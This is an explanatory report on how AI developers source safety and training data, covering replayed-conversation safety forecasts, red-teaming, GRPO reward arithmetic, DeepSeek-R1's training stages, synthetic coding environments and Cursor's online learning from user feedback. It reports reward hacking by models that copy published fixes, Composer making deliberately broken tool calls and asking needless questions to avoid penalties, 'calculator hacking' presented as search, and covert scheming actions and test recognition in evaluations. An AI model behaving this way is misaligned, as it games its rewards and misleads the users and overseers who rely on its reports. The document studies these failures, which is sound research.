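Long conversations remain difficult because a worrying pattern may emerge only gradually. OpenAI built a separate test from realistic long exchanges that were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. It later tested "safety summaries" to recognise risks that emerge only over time, but limited them to self-harm and harm to others.

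### Continuing conversations that went wrong

Anthropic has reused old conversations to test whether newer models can recover from an earlier model's mistakes. In late 2025, it took real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button, about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. It gave each new model the conversation so far, including the older model's replies, and had it write the next reply. The test is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said before.

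| Test about suicide and self-harm | Source of the conversations | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | Synthetic | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | Test scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continued conversations | Real users and older models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The figures are the shares of responses that were appropriate. The older Opus 4.1 scores almost as well as its successors on single messages but much worse on real conversations. Much of that gap also appears in the longer test scenarios, so the length of a conversation may matter as much as its source.

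The two kinds of sycophancy test seemed to conflict. In one, a Claude model played the user over dozens of exchanges and another model graded the result. The three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when they continued a broad set of older real conversations, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes these results to a tradeoff with warmth, as it had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes more than users liked. The low percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations with bad answers, and some may have needed little correction.

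Tests like these are possible only after users have had the conversations. Anthropic has the conversations about self-harm because people in distress had already talked to an older model, which sometimes responded badly.

### Replaying ordinary traffic before a release

A collection of known failures doesn't show how often a new model will fail. To estimate this, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays ordinary ChatGPT conversations with a model it has yet to release:

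1. They take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5 grades the answers for known kinds.
4. The share of bad answers becomes the forecast, which they compare with the actual rate after release.

The forecasts are based on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. The sample included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded Temporary Chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with attachments. If people are more likely to discuss sensitive matters in Temporary Chats, the forecasts will underrepresent those matters.

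Replaying conversations was compared with using OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, replaying was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

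For example, answers that assisted violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 15.9 with GPT-5.4. Replaying had predicted 15.9, while tests on the challenging prompts had pointed to a rise. Both methods used prompts from real users, so replaying was more accurate because its sample was representative.

Replaying did less well against a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replaying was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It was more useful in the 11 categories where behaviour changed considerably, and was closer in 8 of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across releases. The company calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but the researchers revised them after the release, before looking at the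 outcomes.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how tools behave. An audit of replayed conversations would still have caught this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

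Replayed conversations also look real to the model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of conventional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes the result less informative.

OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

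A developer may not need its own users' conversations to make a rough forecast. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to agentic work, in which models use tools over many steps. WildChat contains little agentic work. Outsiders can replay public conversations, but they need a company's private data to check whether the forecasts came true.

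### Safety data made without users

Developers can't learn about a danger from user conversations until it appears in them, and some dangers are too serious to wait for a real case. Developers therefore have people attack a model before its release, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the public could use it. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and healthcare. OpenAI then used prompts from both red-teamers and users in the training on refusals.

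Such testing can also prevent ordinary misuse. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in its evaluations that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts before any customer had access.

Experts also have blind spots. OpenAI's testers for GPT-4 typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and the company thought their backgrounds had probably influenced which political and ethical questions they explored. Users all over the world will bring up situations that such a group would not think of.

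Developers can also train on written rules. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a specification against scheming before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have occurred because the models got better at recognising tests.

Synthetic tests can rank models much as real conversations do. Sheahan and Carroll had models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of public chats, and an OpenAI model judged the answers. The resulting ranking of the 11 models they could compare almost matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations (rank correlation 0.97). They aren't sure why. The public chats may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or Petri's scores may depend more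 on everyday errors than on the serious dangers it was designed to test.

Outsiders can test a chatbot without access to anyone's conversations. Common Sense Media (2026) used accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered sources of help and kept doing so if they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

Real use can expose faults that planned tests miss, even with few users. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The staff encountered failures that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

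## Where do the data for reasoning and coding come from?

Models now learn much of their mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which they practise on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, whose R1 model made the method widely known, concluded in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the method depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. The questions can come from exams, public code, paid experts, a company's own staff or other models, and sometimes from users.

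### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

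Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full method also limits the size of each update and includes a KL penalty, as in RLHF.

Suppose a model attempts an algebra problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt has one of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, points out that the exact values depend on how a developer calculates the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared differences by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54.

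| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If the model always fails or always succeeds at a question, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Rare results count for more because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges their advantages. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

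A larger group of attempts is more likely to include at least one success on a hard problem. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in about 85% of groups, compared with only about 1% if it solves the problem 25% of the time. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, used the same number for its latest models, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), and discarded groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed.

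The right difficulty changes as a model improves, so developers need a steady supply of new problems. For its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA replaced older problems with more recent collections and profiled the rewards before training began (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

Ordinary chats rarely meet these requirements. There is no answer key for a message apologising to a sister. A question about the capital of Peru has one, but a current model will answer it correctly every time, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table. The old answers in a transcript are also of little use, because GRPO uses attempts written by the version of the model in training, known as on-policy data.

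### DeepSeek-R1's problems

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a fuller account in *Nature* that September, including the number of prompts it used for reinforcement learning.

| Domain | Number of prompts | Type of problem | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition questions | A program compares the final answer with the known one |
| Programming | 17,000, along with 8,000 bug fixes | Competition problems and real bugs from GitHub, a website for sharing code | Tests run on the code |
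| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, mostly in chemistry and biology | A program checks the chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles and brain teasers, some of them synthetic | Automatic checks |
| General | 66,000 for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness | Writing, editing, factual questions and role-play | Reward models |

These checks also limited what the model could practise. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check automatically whether they are correct. The science questions have between four and eight options, so a model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time. That is an average of two correct answers in a group of eight. When exactly two are correct, each receives an advantage of +1.73, though the reasoning behind it may be worthless.

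DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from a base model with no SFT. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these problems because it had found that a model can learn to exploit a reward model during long training.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts. The model also began to write much longer solutions and check its work more often. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. It used no worked solutions written by labellers and no ratings from users.

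However, the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and sometimes solved such problems before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek thinks this earlier training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can greatly improve its reasoning without user feedback, but its improvement also depended on a large body of human writing.

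### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It also did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero had written many of the original solutions, and annotators and other models rewrote them in a more conversational style.
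2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning solutions that had passed a check, and most of the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
4. More reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with general prompts and reward models added only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

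The table shows how scores changed at each stage. Three of the tests cover mathematics and programming, and the other three cover instruction-following and chat.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 (after stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, programming contest rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
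| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real bugs | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general chat | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard, demanding user requests | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Practising on checkable problems in stage 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points but did little to improve the chat scores, one of which fell. In stage 4, the scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rose by about 25 and 17 points, while AIME rose by less than 2. The programming rating also rose considerably, though this may have come from the 1,300 steps of further reasoning practice before DeepSeek added the preference rewards. DeepSeek didn't test the two parts of stage 4 separately.

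Some user prompts entered R1's training through the preference data for its helpfulness reward model. This model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek took the questions from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. It had its general chat model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the answers instead of asking users to. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised.

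DeepSeek kept this part of training short because, when it trained for longer on the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, similarly explains that developers establish reasoning skills with rule-based rewards before they introduce preferences because new reasoning skills are fragile.

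### Building one coding task

R1 improved less at software engineering than at competition problems. DeepSeek explained that it had done little large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) on software engineering tasks because checking changes to a whole software project takes a long time. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025) reports that R1 still had considerable influence on other researchers. By 2026, developers were building many RL environments for software work.

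For an invented example, take a public code library that reads dates. A programmer reports that it accepts 29 February 2023, which doesn't exist, and another programmer later submits a fix. Xiaomi's method would turn this into a practice task as follows:

1. Choose the problem. Xiaomi collects proposed code changes and the reports linked to them, called issues, from GitHub. It removes duplicates and cases that it can't reproduce.
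2. Write the instructions. If the issue describes the change fully, it becomes the task. Otherwise, a language model writes a description from the fix, with orders not to reveal how the fix works.
3. Prepare the workspace. Software called a container holds an isolated copy of the library and everything it needs to run, set to the version just before the fix.
4. Add tests that the model can't see. One gives the library 29 February 2023 and expects an error, so it must fail before the fix and pass after it. Others check that valid dates still work, so they must pass both times.
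5. Repeat the tests. Xiaomi runs them eight times and rejects tasks whose results vary, because a test that sometimes fails at random would give random rewards.
6. Audit the task. A coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, makes four attempts. A second agent reads the attempts and compares its own judgement of each with the test results.

The audit looks for tests that reject good solutions or accept bad ones. If the hidden test requires the message "no such date" but the instructions don't mention it, a correct solution with different wording will fail. An incorrect solution might reject only 29 February 2023 and still accept 29 February in every other non-leap year, yet pass because the test covers no other date.

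Such mistakes directly distort what the model learns. If two of eight attempts are correct, but the tests reject one of them and accept a wrong one instead, the wrong attempt gets +1.73 and the rejected correct one gets −0.58. Training then makes the wrong solution more likely and the correct one less likely. The error can't be detected from the pass rate alone, because two attempts still pass.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a related process for DeepSeek's newer model. One agent selects a starting point in a project and designs new features that would be difficult to add. Others build the workspace, attempt the task and inspect the result. A repair agent then corrects faults and adjusts requirements that are too easy or too hard. DeepSeek also trains its model to create better tasks by rewarding it for making them difficult and correct. This automation makes it possible to produce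 tasks in bulk, but agents based on similar models may miss the same faults.

The companies report large gains. During reinforcement learning, Xiaomi's larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and its smaller model improved from 48.7 to 65.7. Each comparison uses the same model before and after training, so a different base model can't explain the gains. But the training also included office, design and security tasks, so the coding tasks may not account for all of the improvement.

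DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training V4.1-Flash to better synthetic tasks and environments, since it used standard training methods. The company's own assessment doesn't separate the effect of the tasks' quality from the effect of how much the model trained on them. It does show that DeepSeek thinks improving tasks and environments is the most worthwhile use of further effort.

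### Staff, experts and simulated workplaces

Xiaomi gets practice tasks from several sources besides public code. It collects development requests from its employees, such as adding a feature or tidying up old code, and has agents write tests for them. Agents also derive tasks from functions in existing programs, without needing a bug report or a proposed change. Xiaomi adds public datasets and material from licensed data vendors.

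Some vendors, such as Surge AI, sell tasks written by specialists. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) tests five of Surge AI's datasets, which cover software engineering, instructions with many constraints, long tasks with tools, professional charts and business documents. The researchers trained a separate add-on to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super on each dataset and compared each resulting model with the original under the same conditions. This isolates each dataset's contribution better than the usual practice of training on all of them together.

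On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, the original model often acted before looking for the information it needed. In 74.3% of tasks, it opened neither the email inbox nor Slack, a workplace messaging service. After training on the tool-use dataset, the model checked these sources more often, and the share of tasks in which it opened neither fell to 41.2%.

Office work often has no single correct result, so developers write rubrics for judging answers. If a model has to find an unpaid invoice and write to the supplier, a program can check that it marked the right invoice and left the other records unchanged. Another language model can judge whether the email explains the delay clearly. Xiaomi has several models apply its rubrics and looks for disagreements, which can indicate that a criterion is ambiguous. It also tests the rubrics on wrong solutions that look correct.

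Simulated workplaces provide such tasks without access to a real company's accounts. Xiaomi's agents create files, fill databases and build local imitations of business software. Every attempt starts from the same state, and the model can make mistakes without deleting a real customer's records. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a finance environment NVIDIA built, in which a model searches US company filings, extracts evidence and submits an answer with its sources.

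Synthetic data are older than these environments and can be used at other stages of training. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI describes generating agentic data on a large scale, then training its model in real and synthetic environments. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a separate family of six open models, describes using about 10 trillion synthetic tokens during pre-training.

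Several of these reports disclose their sources in enough detail to compare, as does *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's account of an earlier model.

| Report | Practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Scale or public release |
|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Mathematics, code, science, safety, tool use, long documents and puzzles | 37 datasets in 21 environments, most of them public |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Public code, work by staff and partners, simulated business software | Millions of simulated workspaces running at once |
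| *MiMo-V2.6* | Public code, staff requests, existing programs, vendors, simulated workplaces, visual design and security bugs | About 25,000 attempts per training step; some environments public |
| *K2-Horizon* | Search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction-following | Training data public for all six models |

Developers publish more about the cost of computing than about the cost of paying people to make the tasks. DeepSeek estimated the cost of post-training R1, including R1-Zero, at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. That excludes the cost of training the base model. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller model. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the larger model's cost, or about $330,000, and the rest was split almost equally between generating attempts at the tasks and updating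 the model. The breakdown doesn't include what Xiaomi paid vendors or the staff who built the environments, so the full cost of the data was higher.

### Copying from a stronger model

A developer can also use SFT to train a model on a stronger model's solutions to problems, which is called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, and reports that they reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions of those models. DeepSeek estimated that creating the examples took 5,000 hours of chip time, or about $10,000 at the same rental price.

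Developers can also combine copying with practice. Xiaomi distilled MiMo-V2.6 into a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and then trained the smaller model in its public environments, where it kept improving on a range of tasks. In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, the smaller or less specialised model writes its own attempts and learns from a teacher model's assessment of each token. It therefore gets guidance on the mistakes it makes, rather than only examples of the teacher's work.

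A developer can also train a model on its own successful attempts. In *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reports that it trained agents for its previous model by repeating this self-distillation and rewarding the final outcome. For GLM-5, it developed methods for learning from longer interactions.

Distillation makes it harder to work out where an ability came from. DeepSeek says that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without intentionally adding synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had used user data to improve those models, DeepSeek could have benefited indirectly. So even when a company with few users builds a strong model, user data may have contributed to the model's abilities.

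Copying is also more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because it requires an existing teacher model. DeepSeek argues that training on human solutions tends to limit a model to human ways of reasoning, and a model that only copies another may be limited in a similar way. Reinforcement learning can go further because it rewards any method that passes the check, including one that no teacher used.

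### Shortcuts and narrow practice

That freedom also leads to reward hacking. In one of Xiaomi's tasks, a model that had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a program for testing software, installed a newer version and read the corrected code. In other tasks, it downloaded repaired files or looked up the original fix in a project's public history. Many programmers would sensibly look for an existing fix, but a model that copies one gets no practice in solving the problem.

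The effect on GRPO can be large. Suppose two of eight attempts solve a problem honestly, two copy the published fix and four fail. The honest and copied solutions all pass the tests, so each gets an advantage of +1.00. Xiaomi uses another model to look for such shortcuts and sets their reward to zero before calculating the advantages. The honest solutions then get +1.73 each, while the copies and failures get −0.58.

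Xiaomi also tries to remove opportunities to cheat. It deletes later versions of the code, old build files and stored copies of the solution, and cuts the workspace off from the internet. An agent then searches for remaining loopholes. It found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen during training, and the company repeated the process until the agent found none. But a model that improves during training may discover shortcuts the agent missed, so Xiaomi continues to audit the model's attempts.

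A model can pass a check for the wrong reason even when it isn't cheating. In one set of security tasks, the model gets a program with a known bug and has to write an input that triggers it. Large programs can crash in dozens of places, so a crash alone doesn't show that the model found the right bug. Xiaomi requires both the type of error and its location in the code to match the original bug report. OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-finding project, provides tens of thousands of confirmed bugs, which makes it easy to create many tasks with the same check.

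Abundant checks can also make training too narrow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents trained in only one type of environment tend to overfit to its reward: they learn what earns points there without improving elsewhere. NVIDIA designed its finance environment around the abilities that one benchmark measures, so a higher score on that benchmark is weaker evidence of general finance skill than an improvement on unfamiliar work.

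Developers try to prevent this by varying both the tasks and the harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. Xiaomi builds several simple harnesses for training, because a model that practises with only one may learn habits that depend on that harness's commands. NVIDIA also used a range of harnesses for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Using several harnesses adds technical variety, but developers still have to know which kinds of work to include.

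### How users' requests help to choose tasks

Developers can learn from real requests what their training environments lack. Suppose an office worker asks a model to merge two lists of suppliers, and complains when it deletes a company because one list spells the name differently. A developer who learns of the weakness from this complaint can build a similar task, with invented supplier lists and a test that every company remains.

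DeepSeek does this with its own staff and outside partners. It encourages them to use its latest model in their daily work and, if they choose, to send back records of the interactions along with their feedback. The records show which business tools people use and what information the tools exchange, so DeepSeek can build imitations of those tools. It also reconstructs situations where the model failed and trains later versions to handle them.

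For coding, DeepSeek selects sessions with highly complex tasks or poor results and removes near-duplicates. This selection suits GRPO, because a task the model has already mastered produces no training signal. An agent then checks whether the project can run in a container and whether a program can verify the result. Many real requests will fail these checks, for instance because they depend on a private database or the user never made clear what they wanted.

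The people in these programmes use a deployed model, but they are employees and selected partners rather than the general public. They can explain a failure in more detail than a stranger who clicks thumbs-down, and can share files that a consumer might not want to upload. A company without a popular chatbot could collect the same kind of data from its own programmers.

More users could still reveal more unusual problems. Most of the 800,000 SFT examples for R1 contain only one question and one answer, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit the model in longer conversations. User transcripts could provide realistic examples of people changing their minds or adding requirements partway through. Some recent training recipes also still include preference learning. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA lists RLHF as a separate stage after training in many environments.

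Neither DeepSeek nor Xiaomi reports how many of its coding tasks began as a real person's request, or how well its model would have done without those tasks. DeepSeek does say that its coding environments come from only two sources, real people's sessions and public code.

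## When do coding tools learn from their users?

Companies that make coding tools can often find out what users did with an answer, which chatbot companies can rarely do. If a coding assistant writes a function, the programmer keeps, changes or deletes it in the same editor, and may test it a few minutes later. Programmers give this implicit feedback as they work, without having to rate the answer.

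Some of these signals are more informative than others. Suppose the assistant writes a function that calculates postage. If the programmer accepts the code, it looked right at a glance. If it's still there an hour later, the programmer has found no reason to remove it. If it passes a test, it does at least what the test checks. But a programmer may keep code that contains a rare bug, or delete correct code because the plan has changed.

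Companies mostly publish how often users accept suggested code and how much of it they keep. Both measures can rise because a model has become better at solving problems, or because its suggestions match programmers' habits more closely, arrive at better moments or are less ambitious.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor, a code editor made by the start-up Anysphere, has trained models on both kinds of signal. Its older system, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. By September 2025, Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

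Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor turns acceptances into a reward. Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

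A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. At a 10% chance, the average reward is -0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

To improve the model, Cursor estimates which change to its weights would raise the average reward. It does this by averaging

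reward × gradient of log p(suggestion | code)

over the suggestions programmers have seen. The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make that suggestion more likely. A negative reward reverses it.

Like GRPO, this calculation requires on-policy data. After an update, the model makes different suggestions, and users haven't reacted to those yet. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next step. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

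The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model had shown 100 suggestions and users had accepted 30, the new one would have shown 79 and users would again have accepted about 30. Rejected suggestions would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

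Most of the measured improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that programmers didn't want. This usefully reduces interruptions, but it is weak evidence that the model can write code it couldn't write before. Jain acknowledges that a high acceptance rate depends partly on when the model makes suggestions, and that even a model with perfect reasoning sometimes couldn't predict what a programmer will do next.

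A company can also raise the acceptance rate without changing the model that writes the code. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, scored each request with a small statistical formula. The formula had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Jain's best guess is that the formula predicted acceptance.

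### A new version every five hours

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published on 26 March 2026, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
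2. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training step calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the updated model on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that no ability has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting responses to it.

The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose programmers keep more edits when the model writes fewer comments. Training on last month's sessions would keep rewarding the model for writing fewer comments, even after it had stopped writing useful ones. Cursor would see from fresh sessions that users had begun to object.

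The method also needs a large batch of interactions for each update, because the rewards are noisy. Cursor collects several billion tokens for each cycle. If an average session contained 100,000 tokens, each billion would take 10,000 sessions. A company with a few hundred programmers would struggle to run this cycle several times a day, though it could use their sessions in other ways.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in a live comparison with real users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

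These gains are modest. If users had previously kept 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margin of error, and report no change in scores on programming benchmarks. The drop in delay makes the other two results harder to interpret, because people may be more patient with a faster tool. The drop in dissatisfied messages suggests that users liked the new version better, but it doesn't show whether that version could handle harder tasks.

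### What Composer learned to avoid

Composer also learned ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. It often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command, and some of its calls were invalid. Cursor at first discarded these cases from the training data, so they never received a negative reward. Composer then learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

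Discarding examples that contain broken tool calls can make those calls more common when an honest attempt is likely to be penalised. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and the model succeeds 30% of the time. The average reward is −0.4, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Responses that are never penalised then become more likely, including broken calls, because those examples are discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

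The other case was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some questions are helpful when a request is ambiguous, but the flawed reward always favored asking more. The share of responses with an edit would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

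This second failure also shows that a model can raise the share of edits users keep by attempting only easy ones. If it makes 100 edits and users keep 80, the rate is 80%. If it then skips the 20 hardest edits, of which users would have kept 8, the rate rises to 90%, although users now keep 72 edits instead of 80. To interpret a rise in the rate, a reader would also need to know how many edits each version made and how difficult the tasks were.

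Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a better score, while real users trying to finish their work will complain. They conclude that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

This condition is hard to meet. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a programmer may keep an edit that long even if it has a security flaw or fails only at the end of the month.

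### Why simulation still comes first

Jackson and colleagues write that simulated environments, where models practice on tasks with automatic tests, are the primary way to train coding models like Composer, and that this has worked very well. Cursor doesn't present live use as a replacement for this training. Programming suits simulation because a developer can reproduce the files, commands and results on another computer.

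Real programmers are hard to simulate. They may give vague instructions, change direction halfway through or dislike a solution that passes every test. Researchers are building models that imitate users, but these models make mistakes of their own. Training on live use avoids this problem because the users are real. It is therefore most valuable for teaching what tests can't check, such as whether to ask a question first or how much of a file to rewrite.

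Much of Composer's ability also comes from work done outside Cursor. For Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor started from the published weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cursor then trained it further on a large body of code and used reinforcement learning with a simulated version of its own tools. Cursor hasn't disclosed what other data it added, so outsiders can't tell how much its users contributed.

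Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to change as models take on longer tasks. Users may return only every few hours, so they will give feedback less often, but on finished pieces of work. Cursor is also looking into training versions of Composer for particular organisations whose code follows its own patterns. The purpose of that training would be to fit users' habits more closely.

### The code a programmer leaves behind

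Tab and Composer learn from whether users keep the model's code. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has tried training a model to imitate the code that users finally settle on. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method in CodeBuddy, a Tencent tool that completes code as people type. CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, the company's cloud-computing division.

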